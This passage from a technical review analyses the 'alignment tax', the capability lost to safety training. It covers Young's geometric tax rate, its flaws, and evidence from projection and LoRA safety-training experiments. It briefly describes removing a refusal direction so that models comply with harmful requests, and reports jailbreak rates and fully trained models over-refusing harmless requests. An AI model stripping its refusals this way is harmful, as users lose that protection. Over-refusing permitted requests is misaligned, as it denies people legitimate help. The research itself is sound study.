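$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x\, \in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat D(x)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

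Here *D̂*(*x*) is the share of safety examples with prompt *x*, and the divergence *D*_KL measures how much the target answers for safety differ from those for the task. If 2% of the safety prompts also appear in the task data, the average divergence on them is 3, and λ = 0.5, then the gap is at most 0.03. If no prompts are shared, the gap is zero. As in Wachi and colleagues' formula, safety and usefulness conflict only on prompts where the safe answer differs from the useful one. The proof again assumes that the model is flexible enough to learn the right answers to each prompt separately.

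The other strategy keeps the fine-tuned weights within a distance ε of the safe model's. By the safety theorem, a smaller ε means a smaller possible loss of safety. The capability theorem guarantees a fixed improvement on the task, but it can't hold for every ε, because at ε = 0 the model doesn't change. Its proof works only when ε is large enough to allow the step in weight space that it uses.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B. Coding data, which shared few prompts with the alignment data, gave the smallest capability gap, and general instruction data gave a larger one. Staying close to the original weights preserved alignment well but limited the capability gained. However, the "safety" data in these tests was Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers from GPT-4, and the researchers measured the error on training examples. The experiments show how two datasets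 compete in training, but they provide little evidence about how much capability a model loses by refusing harmful requests.

The paper's theorems are upper bounds on what a developer loses, although the paper describes them as fundamental limits. They can guarantee that a loss is small, but proving that it is large, or that no method could avoid it, would require a lower bound.

### A curve that nobody has observed

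The main objection to the fixed-safety definition is that it refers to the best possible model, while experiments find only the best model so far. Before model B existed, the developer in the invented example could say only that the tax was at most 8 points. Model B reduced the bound to 5, and a later method may reduce it again, although the true tax for that set of models never changed. Lin and colleagues leave the theoretical minimum to future work. Young derives an elliptical trade-off curve from the geometry of a model's activations and argues that weight averaging only follows a straight line inside it. However, Hu and colleagues' merged models did better than a straight line.

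Even the upper bound depends on knowing how well the best unsafe model scores. If someone trained an unsafe model that scored 77%, the bound on the tax would go back up from 5 points to 8. Since companies rarely perfect an unsafe model, published comparisons may understate the tax.

Chance also biases the measured tax, because the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. Suppose ten safety methods all truly reach 69%, and each measured score has an independent error of about 0.6 points. The highest of the ten will average about 70%, so the tax will look about 1 point smaller than it is. Retesting the winning method on new questions removes this bias.

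If several methods reach the same limit, that is some evidence that the limit is real. *Selective Generalization*, a forum post, describes several ways of teaching Qwen3-8B to give misaligned answers to medical questions while keeping it aligned elsewhere. The results fell along a consistent frontier between success at the narrow task and alignment on broad questions. But the methods all relied on the same 300 or so examples of good behaviour, so the limit might come from the data, and more examples could move the frontier.

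In some branches of engineering, designers can calculate the limit of a trade-off. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* gives the example of a linear controller, where protection against the worst disturbances reduces average performance. Engineers know the equations for such a system, but researchers don't have equations that relate a language model's training to its behaviour.

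The tax has a calculable lower bound when the capability test and the safety requirement directly conflict. Suppose a safety level requires refusing 30 of the 1,000 questions in a chemistry test, and an unsafe model could answer 24 of those 30 correctly while matching any safe model on the other 970. Every safe model then scores at least 2.4 percentage points below the unsafe model, whatever its training method. A maths test has no questions that must be refused, so this argument gives a lower bound of zero.

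A developer can also make the curve observable by considering a smaller set of methods, such as all published ones that fit within a given budget on a given date. The tax is then a maximum over a list, and the only uncertainty is measurement error. It will change as researchers publish better methods, but a company deciding this year whether to release a safe model can only use the methods it has.

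## The tax as an angle inside the model

Drawing a trade-off curve requires training many models, and a better training method can always move the curve. Young proposes calculating the curve before any safety training, from the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. The result depends on the angle between the direction that makes the model safer and the direction that makes it better at a task.

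### Activations and directions

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin of a graph to a point. In the same way, the 4,096 numbers Llama 2 7B uses per token give an arrow, or vector, in 4,096 dimensions. Safety training changes the model's weights, so the same prompt then produces slightly different activations and the arrow moves.

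The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, illustrate it with vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. In their formulation, an activation vector *h* is a sum

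$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots,$$

where *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *x*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The features can be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

When two directions are perpendicular, a model can have more of one feature with no change in the other. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but a model may need many more features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the networks stored extra ones in non-perpendicular directions. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature's direction overlaps slightly with some of the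 others, so a change in safety could slightly affect an unrelated skill.

The hypothesis is popular, but it does not hold for every feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. It lists sentiment, truthfulness and refusal among the features that researchers have found to be directions. However, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can describe. Even the word arithmetic works less often than the example suggests. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

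Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be judged true or false only for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the state of the board with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to detect a feature. Probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for the player's own pieces and the opponent's were right 99% of the time.

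A successful probe shows that the activations contain a feature, but the model may not use it. Young's theory requires directions that the model uses, because the safety gain has to come from moving the activations. The best evidence that models use such directions is for refusal. Young cites a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and removing its direction made them comply with harmful ones.

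### Young's definitions

Young works with the activations at a single layer. The safety direction *v*\* is a vector of length 1, chosen so that the inner product ⟨*v*\*, *h*⟩ measures how much safety-relevant content the activations have. Young takes this direction as given. If *v*\* captures only refusals of obviously harmful requests, the theory describes the tax on those refusals, and a developer could move a model along *v*\* with little loss of capability without making it much safer in other ways.

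For each task *i*, let *f*ᵢ(*h*) be a smooth measure of performance, such as the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Its gradient ∇*f*ᵢ points the way that performance rises fastest. The capability direction is the gradient divided by its own length:

$$c_i = \frac{\nabla f_i(h)}{\lVert \nabla f_i(h) \rVert}.$$

This definition works even if the skill has no neat linear representation, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. Young acknowledges that the safety and capability directions may rotate over larger shifts.

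Safety training shifts the activations by a vector δ. The shift differs between prompts, so Young uses the average. The theory therefore concerns average performance, as on a benchmark, and not performance on the worst prompt an attacker could find. Young expects the tax to be higher for safety against attackers.

The size of the shift has a limit, the perturbation budget *B*, so that ‖δ‖ ≤ *B*. This limit comes from RLHF's penalty for straying from the starting model. On average, the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' output probabilities are. For small shifts,

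$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\, \delta,$$

where the matrix *F*, the Fisher information, describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a shift in each direction. Young simplifies this by assuming the same response in every direction, equal to the average eigenvalue of *F*. If that average is 0.04 and the training allows a divergence of 0.02, then *B* = 1. Doubling the budget would require four times the divergence.

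The safety gain and the change in capability *i* are

$$\Delta_S = \langle v^*, \delta \rangle, \qquad \Delta_{C_i} = \langle c_i, \delta \rangle.$$

These are distances along the two directions, not benchmark points. To convert the capability change to points, a developer would multiply it by the length of the gradient. If a unit shift in the right direction adds 10 points on maths and 2 on translation, a capability change of −0.5 means a loss of 5 points on maths and 1 on translation.

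Finally, let *C* be the space spanned by all the capability directions, meaning every vector one can make by scaling and adding them. *P*_C *v*\* is the projection of the safety direction onto *C*, like the shadow of a stick on the ground. The alignment tax rate is the squared length of that shadow:

$$\tau = \lVert P_C v^* \rVert^2.$$

The tax τ runs from 0, when safety is perpendicular to every capability, to 1, when the safety direction lies entirely within *C*. With one capability at an angle α to safety, τ = cos² α. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) uses a similar name for an unrelated quantity, the distortion from breaking continuous scientific data into discrete tokens.

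These definitions apply to each layer separately, so a model with 28 layers has 28 tax rates. Lee and colleagues cite experiments on one such model in which probes and steering for refusal and five other behaviours worked best at layer 15, so that layer would be a sensible place to start.

### The curve for one capability

The central theorem gives the greatest possible safety gain for any chosen change in one capability. Young proves it with coordinates, but it is quicker to split each vector into a part along *c* and a part perpendicular to it. Let *u* be the unit vector perpendicular to *c* in the plane that contains *c* and *v*\*, on the same side as *v*\*. Then

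$$v^* = c\cos\alpha + u\sin\alpha.$$

Taking the inner product with the shift δ gives the safety gain:

$$\Delta_S = \langle c, \delta\rangle \cos\alpha + \langle u, \delta\rangle \sin\alpha = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \langle u, \delta\rangle \sin\alpha.$$

The capability change Δ_C fixes the first term. It also uses up some of the budget, because the part of δ along *c* has length |Δ_C|. By Pythagoras, the part of δ perpendicular to *c* can be no longer than √(*B*² − Δ_C²). Safety gains most when all of that part points along *u*, so the greatest possible gain is

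$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

This curve is an arc of an ellipse. Each point on it is reachable by some shift within the budget, and no shift within the budget goes beyond it.

If capability must not change, Δ_C = 0 and the greatest safety gain is *B* sin α, which equals *B*√(1 − τ). Young calls this gain tax-free safety. With α = 60° and *B* = 1, the tax rate is 0.25 and the tax-free gain is √0.75, or about 0.87. A shift along the safety direction would gain the maximum of 1, so about 87% of the maximum can be gained without changing capability.

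The table shows the greatest safety gain at three angles for *B* = 1:

| Capability change | α = 60° | α = 90° | α = 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, but only 120° involves a tax in the ordinary sense. At 120°, the last 13% of the safety gain requires a capability loss of 0.5. At 60°, the developer gets the same extra safety by improving the capability by 0.5, so the tax is negative. Squaring the cosine removes the sign that distinguishes the two cases, so a developer would need to know the sign as well as τ.

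Young's descriptions are inconsistent. Young calls α = 0 a trade-off in which any safety gain requires a capability loss, but under the gradient definition the safety and capability directions are identical at that angle, so safety and capability rise together. The description would be right if Δ_C counted losses, or if the angle were 180°. Elsewhere Young recognises that safety and capability can improve together, giving a result on how improving a capability can "subsidize" safety and suggesting that capable models might be harder to misuse when using the capability also triggers their safety features.

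At 120°, the capability lost per unit of added safety rises along the curve. It starts at 2, where capability is unchanged, and grows without limit as the safety gain approaches 1. A capability loss of 0.1 raises the safety gain from 0.87 to 0.91, and a loss of 0.2 raises it to 0.95. Under the theory, a developer who can settle for slightly less than the maximum safety gain should therefore be able to avoid most of the tax.

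Even at 90°, where τ = 0, safety and capability draw on the same budget. A developer who leaves capability unchanged can use all of it for safety, but one who also wants to raise capability by 0.5 has only 0.87 left for safety.

### Measuring the angle

The angle between two vectors depends on how one measures distance in the space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that one can stretch the vectors at a model's last layer and adjust the vectors for its output words to compensate. The output probabilities stay exactly the same, but most angles change, so there is no reason to expect the ordinary angle to be the meaningful one. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue for a similar reason that anyone who makes a claim about angles should state which geometry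 it assumes.

The KL penalty measures a shift by its effect on the model's outputs, which gives a natural way to define distances and angles. Young extends the theory to the full matrix *F* by rescaling the space so that equal distances have equal effects on the outputs, then measuring angles there. The curve keeps its shape, but the numbers can change a lot. Suppose *F* is four times as large for shifts perpendicular to *v*\* as for shifts along it. The 60° angle then becomes about 41°, the tax rate rises from 0.25 to 0.57, and the share of the safety gain available with capability unchanged falls from 87% to 65%.

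How researchers find the safety direction also matters. A probe is a set of weights for reading a feature from the activations, while a difference between average activations, such as Arditi and colleagues' refusal vector, is a movement from one point to another. Both are lists of numbers, but Yao and colleagues show that they change differently when the space is stretched. Young's capability directions are gradients, which behave like probes, so comparing them with a refusal vector requires an extra assumption about the geometry.

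### Several capabilities

With more than one capability, a developer may want to hold all of them fixed. Write δ_C for the part of the shift that lies in the capability space *C*. The greatest safety gain is then

$$\Delta_S = \langle v^*, \delta_C\rangle + \sqrt{B^2 - \lVert\delta_C\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{1-\tau}.$$

The reasoning is the same as for one capability. Choosing δ_C determines every capability change, and the rest of the budget goes to the part of the safety direction outside *C*, which has length √(1 − τ). With δ_C = 0, the tax-free gain is again *B*√(1 − τ). Because of the square root, this gain stays large at moderate tax rates. A rate of 0.1 leaves 95% of the maximum gain, 0.5 leaves 71%, and 0.9 leaves 32%.

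Young also gives each task its own rate,

$$\tau_i = \langle v^*, c_i\rangle^2.$$

If the safety direction is at 120° to the maths direction and 100° to the translation direction, the tax rates are 0.25 for maths and 0.03 for translation. A unit shift along the safety direction would change maths capability by −0.5 and translation capability by about −0.17.

The joint rate for several tasks is not usually the sum of the separate ones. If the columns of a matrix *C* hold the capability directions,

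$$\tau = (C^\top v^*)^\top (C^\top C)^{-1} (C^\top v^*).$$

For two tasks, let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the cosines of the angles between each task and safety, and *r* the cosine of the angle between the two tasks. The formula becomes

$$\tau = \frac{a_1^2 + a_2^2 - 2r a_1 a_2}{1 - r^2}.$$

If the tasks are perpendicular, *r* = 0 and the rates simply add up. Now suppose that both tasks make an angle of 120° with safety, so that each has a rate of 0.25 and the sum is 0.5. The formula simplifies to τ = 0.5/(1 + *r*):

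| Angle between the tasks | *r* | Joint rate | Safety gain with both tasks unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

At 60° the tasks overlap, so protecting one partly protects the other. At 120° all three vectors lie evenly spaced in a plane, and the safety direction is the opposite of the sum of the two capability directions. Each unit of safety gained is then a unit of capability lost across the two tasks. Young notes only that the formula's joint rate can be less than the sum, but it can also be greater, as it is at 120°.

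The increase can be much larger for tasks that closely resemble each other. If two algebra tests have directions about 26° apart, so that *r* = 0.9, and their cosines with safety are 0.1 and −0.1, each has a rate of 0.01, but the joint rate is 0.2, ten times the sum. Safety training would slightly raise one score and lower the other, so requiring both to stay exactly the same rules out a large part of the useful shift. A developer who cared about algebra in general could instead use the average of the two tests, which would have a rate of zero because the cosines cancel.

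The joint rate therefore depends on the list of tasks. Adding a task can never lower it, because the safety direction's projection onto a larger space is at least as long. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, 4,096 capabilities with independent directions would fill the space and make the rate 1 for any safety direction. Anyone who reports a joint rate should say which tasks it covers, just as with an average benchmark drop.

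### Conflicts between safety aims

Safety aims can also conflict with each other, as harmlessness and helpfulness sometimes do. Young uses the same geometry to ask what happens to such a conflict if safety training has to leave a capability unchanged. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two aims' directions, and *a* and *b* the cosines of their angles with the capability. With the capability fixed, only the parts of the two directions perpendicular to it matter. The cosine of the angle θ between those parts is

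$$\cos\theta = \frac{\rho - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}.$$

Statisticians use the same formula for partial correlation, the correlation between two quantities after controlling for a third.

Suppose that a change in reasoning that makes a model more helpful also makes it less harmless. With ρ = −0.2, *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.5, cos θ is about 0.07. The two aims conflict at first but are nearly independent once reasoning is held fixed. Young suggests that developers who face a persistent conflict between safety aims should look for a capability like this and hold it fixed.

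Following the advice to hold reasoning fixed leaves the model exactly as harmless and helpful as the best compromise without that constraint. Young expresses each gain as a share of the most that aim could gain by itself. The largest share that both aims can reach together is cos(θ/2), which rises from 0.63 to 0.73 when reasoning is held fixed. But the constraint also lowers the most that each aim could gain to 0.87 of its previous value, and 0.73 × 0.87 is 0.63 again. A constraint can't make new outcomes possible, though it might help a training method that would otherwise miss the best compromise.

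The theorem as stated is also too broad. Under the theorem, fixing the capability always eases the conflict when *a* and *b* have opposite signs. This holds if ρ is at least *ab*, as in the example above, but it can fail when the aims conflict more strongly. With ρ = −0.8, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.1, cos θ is −0.87, so fixing the capability makes the conflict slightly worse even in Young's terms.

### The case for measuring an angle

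Young's definition is attractive mainly because a developer can calculate the tax rate before any safety training. The calculation requires only a safety direction, which can be estimated from activations on a few sets of prompts, and a gradient for each task. If the rates are accurate, a developer could learn, for example, that maths is at risk but translation is not, and then add maths examples to the training data or choose a method that protects maths.

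Young's theory could also explain why losses are uneven. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, for example, the Qwen model got worse at following instructions but not at graduate-level science. If the theory is right, the direction for following instructions should oppose the safety direction more than the science direction does, after accounting for the lengths of the gradients. This prediction can be tested and found false, which makes it more useful than a general claim that safety training reduces performance.

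Experiments give only an upper bound on the tax. The curve has a further advantage: if Young's assumptions hold, no shift within the budget can do better than it, so a developer can tell how much of a loss was avoidable. In the invented example, suppose that the angle between safety and maths in the helpful-only model is 120°, that *B* = 1, and that a unit shift along the maths direction adds 10 points to the maths score. The maximum safety gain then lowers the maths score by 5 points, which is what safe model B lost compared with the helpful-only model. Safe model A lost 8 points, and losing the extra 3 made it no safer.

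The tax rate is 0.25 for both safe models because it describes the helpful-only model they both started from. It can't help a developer choose between the two training methods, but it can indicate whether safety training is likely to hurt maths performance before either model is trained. Starting from the base model could give a different rate, since its activations and gradients are different.

Some training methods already use a similar idea. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) project the safety updates during reinforcement learning so that they avoid interfering with general abilities. Young treats this as a case of improving safety with δ_C = 0, and fits model averaging, low-rank safety training and uneven losses between tasks into the theory as well.

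Young writes of these earlier findings, "We do not claim these as evidence". Any theory with an adjustable setting between a full trade-off and complete independence would fit them equally well. The paper is a preprint with no experiments, so it doesn't report a tax rate for any real model.

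## Whether the angle predicts the capability lost

Young's tax rate τ would be most useful if it could predict which abilities safety training will damage. As defined, it can't, because it leaves out whether a capability will rise or fall and by how many points. Both are easy to add, but nobody seems to have directly tested whether the corrected rate predicts real losses.

### Gains and losses with the same rate

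τ is the squared cosine of the angle between the safety direction and a capability, so it is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°. With *B* = 1, the largest possible safety gain raises the capability by 0.5 at 60° and lowers it by 0.5 at 120°.

Young describes τ = 1 as the case where "any safety gain requires capability loss". This is true at an angle of 180°, but τ is also 1 at 0°, where safety and capability rise together. With several capabilities, τ = 1 means only that every safety gain raises or lowers at least one of them.

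The paper's corollary on negative tax is a partial reply. It shows that when a chosen capability change also points partly towards safety, the safety gain is larger than the rest of the budget would provide. The equations therefore keep the sign, but a developer who knows only τ can't recover it. The simplest repair is to report the projection without squaring it:

$$s_i = \langle v^*, c_i\rangle.$$

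A negative *s*ᵢ forecasts a loss on task *i* and a positive one forecasts a gain.

The squared version is still useful for working out how much safety a developer gives up to keep capability fixed, though "alignment tax" usually means the capability given up for safety.

### From an angle to points

Young divides each task's gradient by its own length, which discards how strongly the task responds to a shift. Restoring the length gives a forecast of the change in score from a shift of size *B* along the safety direction:

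$$\Delta f_i \approx B\,\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert\, s_i = B\,\langle v^*, \nabla f_i\rangle.$$

Suppose the developer in the invented example makes this forecast for three tasks in the helpful-only model, with *B* = 1.

| Task | *s*ᵢ | Tax rate | Points per unit shift | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | −5 |
| Coding | −0.2 | 0.04 | 30 | −6 |
| Summarising | +0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | +5 |

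Going by the tax rates, the developer would protect maths and summarising and ignore coding. Coding loses the most points, and summarising improves.

Even the repaired forecast applies to a smooth measure of performance, such as the average probability of the correct answer, but most benchmarks count each answer as right or wrong. If safety training lowers the probability of the correct answer from 95% to 70% on every question and the model always gives its most probable answer, the benchmark score doesn't change. On questions with two options, a fall from 52% to 48% on every question would lower the score from 100% to zero. A forecast in benchmark points also requires knowing how many answers are close to changing between right and wrong.

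### The choice of distance

Young's more general version of the theory measures angles with the full Fisher matrix *F*, which can change the tax rate a lot. Take *v*\* = (1, 0) and *c* = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart, and suppose that the outputs respond nine times as strongly along the second axis, so that *F* = diag(1, 9). The method divides the coordinates of each direction by the square roots of these entries, 1 and 3, and rescales the result to length 1. The safety direction stays the same, but *c* becomes (0.5, 0.29) before rescaling, and

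$$\tau = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.29^2} \approx 0.75.$$

The rate has tripled from 0.25 to 0.75, and the safety gain available without changing capability has fallen from 87% of the maximum to 50%. With *F* = diag(9, 1), the rate would instead fall to 0.04.

Real models seem to respond very unevenly in different directions, so assuming an equal response to avoid the problem would probably be inaccurate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated Fisher matrices for blocks of a language model's weights and compared the 64 most sensitive directions in each. For refusals, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total response, about 60 times the average of the other 63. For science questions, it accounted for 27%. These figures describe weights, not activations, so they can't be used to correct a tax rate, but they suggest that the result will depend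 on which prompts a developer uses to estimate *F*.

### Larger shifts

Young's theory is first-order, meaning that it treats capability as changing in a straight line as the activations move. A closer approximation adds a term for curvature:

$$f(h+\delta) \approx f(h) + \langle \nabla f, \delta\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose that moving a distance *x* along the safety direction lowers a score by 2*x* + 6*x*² points. At *x* = 0.1 the straight line predicts 0.2 of the 0.26 points lost. At *x* = 1 it predicts a loss of 2 points, and the model loses 8.

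In Wolf and colleagues' theorems on steering, alignment at first rises in proportion to the strength of the added vector, while helpfulness falls with the square of that strength. In Young's terms, the safety direction is almost perpendicular to capability and τ is close to zero, but a large enough shift still reduces helpfulness.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They steered Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and its safety-trained chat version towards harmful and racist ones, then tested both on MMLU exam questions and programming problems. Programming performance was highest with almost no steering and fell roughly along a parabola as steering strength increased. At a strength of 2.5, the balance of aligned and misaligned answers had reversed, while the drop in MMLU performance was still fairly small.

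A score that peaks near zero steering is hard to reconcile even with a signed forecast, because steering in either direction lowers the score. If the linear term dominated, steering one way would lower the score and steering the other way would raise it.

Steering may be a poor guide to training, however. Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to harm helpfulness less than steering does, because fine-tuning takes many small steps that needn't disturb unrelated behaviour, while steering takes one large step. But a path made of small steps can also curve. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses the opposite problem, fine-tuning that erodes safety. It proves, under its assumptions, that the early loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time multiplies that lower bound by 16, and a slope measured at the start would not reveal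 this growth.

### Finding the safety direction

All these calculations require an estimate of the safety direction, and different methods give different estimates. One natural method is to compare a model's activations before and after alignment. But developers usually prompt the aligned model using a chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends, and the base model using plain text. The comparison then mixes the effects of the training and the template.

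Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured this error in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless questions. In Llama, capturing 95% of the variation in the shift seemed to take about 46 directions with mismatched formatting, but took 12 when both models used the same template. Across the three models, mismatched formatting inflated the number of directions by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

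Matching the templates did not correct the main direction of the shift. Nakamura compared this direction with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which comes from the aligned model alone. The cosine between the two was only 0.18 to 0.39, with or without matching templates. Matching the templates and also subtracting the average shift on harmless questions raised the cosine to 0.50 for Qwen, 0.77 for Llama and 0.86 for Gemma.

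Even after both corrections, two reasonable estimates of the safety direction were about 60° apart in Qwen and 31° apart in Gemma. If one estimate were perpendicular to the maths direction, its tax rate would be zero, but the other's could be as high as 0.75 in Qwen or 0.26 in Gemma. The rate would be that high only if the two estimates differed entirely along the maths direction.

Both methods also require a model that has already learned to refuse, but a forecast has to be made before safety training. The pretrained Llama 2 complied with both harmful and harmless requests, so contrasting the two gave Wolf and colleagues no useful direction. They contrasted safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests instead. A developer with a helpful-only model would probably have to do the same.

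One direction may not be enough to represent safety, either. Nakamura removed the three main directions of the shift from a band of middle layers and counted how often the models still refused harmful requests. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 99% to zero, but Qwen's fell only from 96% to 54% and Llama's from 97% to 80%. Young's theory allows for a safety subspace with several dimensions. Picking the largest directions is not enough to find those dimensions, since removing Llama's second-largest direction by itself did not reduce refusals.

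### Training that avoids capability directions

The indirect evidence comes from methods that keep safety updates away from whatever supports a model's other abilities. In Niu and colleagues' method, the researchers run 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code through the model and record the inputs *K* to each weight matrix *W*. Safety training may then make only changes Δ for which Δ*K* = 0, so that

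$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the matrix gives the same outputs on those examples as before. Since real examples use almost every direction a little, the method allows changes along the ones they hardly use. The researchers trained two models on about 11,000 safety examples, with these results (in %):

| Test | Llama 3 8B before | After | Qwen2.5 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful answers) | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
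| SORRY-Bench (harmful answers) | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

Young takes the small losses on most tests as a sign that the tax rate τ is far below 1, and attributes exceptions on maths and coding to higher rates for those tasks. But in the table, the largest drop, 2.9 points, was in following instructions, while programming barely changed and the maths results were mixed. The small losses also don't show that τ is low, because Young's theory predicts no capability loss at any tax rate if updates avoid the capability directions completely. A high rate would instead reduce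 the gain in safety.

Niu and colleagues' comparison with ordinary training is more informative. When they used the same reinforcement learning with no constraint, the models became safe but lost much of their general ability, so ordinary safety updates seem to overlap with something those abilities depend on. Adding the usual penalty for straying from the original model protected the abilities but lost much of the safety. The projection did well on both safety and ability. Using 2,000 general examples instead of 500 preserved more ability but made the models less safe, as Young's theory predicts when the capability space grows. However, the projected run changed the weights more than the other runs did, so the comparison does not hold the budget fixed and can't give a value for τ.

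*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a method closer to Young's definition, because it works with gradients for particular abilities. It calculates one gradient for each of a few reference datasets, such as one on truthfulness, and removes the part of every safety gradient that lies in the space spanned by these reference gradients. With supervised fine-tuning, this reduced Qwen's average benchmark drop from 3.3 points to 1.2. With fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, it reduced the drop from 5.1 points to 1.9 for Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 for Llama. The paper's summary figure, which also includes safety gains in its average, rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama.

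The benefit depended on which abilities the reference data covered. After ordinary DPO, Qwen's score on short factual questions fell from 3.33% to 1.57%. Protecting a truthfulness gradient raised it to 3.17%, while protecting a helpfulness gradient raised it only to 1.94%. These results are some of the best evidence for the idea behind Young's forecast, that a gradient for an ability carries information about what will damage it.

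The same experiments show why a forecast made before training might be wrong. When the researchers calculated the reference gradients only once, the score on factual questions ended at 1.50%, no better than without protection. Updating the gradients every five steps gave 3.35%. The relevant directions had evidently changed during training, although the fixed gradients did protect the MMLU score.

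Such results don't give a reliable estimate of τ. In the theory, holding capability fixed multiplies the greatest possible safety gain by √(1 − τ). In Qwen's fine-tuning runs, the average of the four safety scores rose by 29.7 points without the projection and 27.4 with it, a ratio of 0.92, which would imply τ ≈ 0.15. But in the runs with DPO alone, the average rose by 16.9 points without the projection and 23.2 with it. A constraint can't raise the greatest possible gain, so either the projected run moved the activations further or ordinary DPO used its budget badly. The estimate of 0.15 could be wrong for the same reasons.

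A third approach restricts the update without choosing which abilities to protect. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added update that can act along only a few directions. They used 4,000 harmful prompts to train three models to refuse, and compared LoRA with training all the weights.

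| Model | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before | 40.05% | 70.43% | 71.2% |
| All weights trained | 0.05% | 67.22% | 60.4% |
| LoRA | 7.80% | 69.47% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before | 18.30% | 54.48% | 45.8% |
| All weights trained | 0.05% | 9.34% | 32.6% |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.49% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B before | 56.70% | 56.81% | 10.0% |
| All weights trained | 0.00% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
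| LoRA | 7.15% | 53.36% | 12.6% |

The researchers read the answers and found that the fully trained Llama and Mistral models often refused harmless requests. The models may therefore still have contained the knowledge needed to answer the MMLU questions they now got wrong.

To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the main directions of each weight change with the main directions of the original weights. The greatest overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. LoRA's changes were larger in most layers, so their size can't explain why they did less harm. LoRA updates for finance and coding overlapped more with the original weights than the safety update did, and they lowered general performance more. These results support the view that direction matters. But the researchers measured the overlap after training and didn't use a separate direction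 for each task, so they could not have used it to predict that Qwen's maths would decline more than its general knowledge.

Young attributes LoRA's small losses to the low overlap expected by chance. A random update with eight directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap with any given capability by only 8/4,096, or 0.2%, which Young considers consistent with losses "within 1%". However, Mistral lost 6% of its MMLU score. The argument also implies that almost any LoRA update would be harmless, but in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, two-stage safety training with LoRA cut Qwen's score on following instructions from 64% to 29%. Training all the weights cut it to 52%.

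### Testing the forecast

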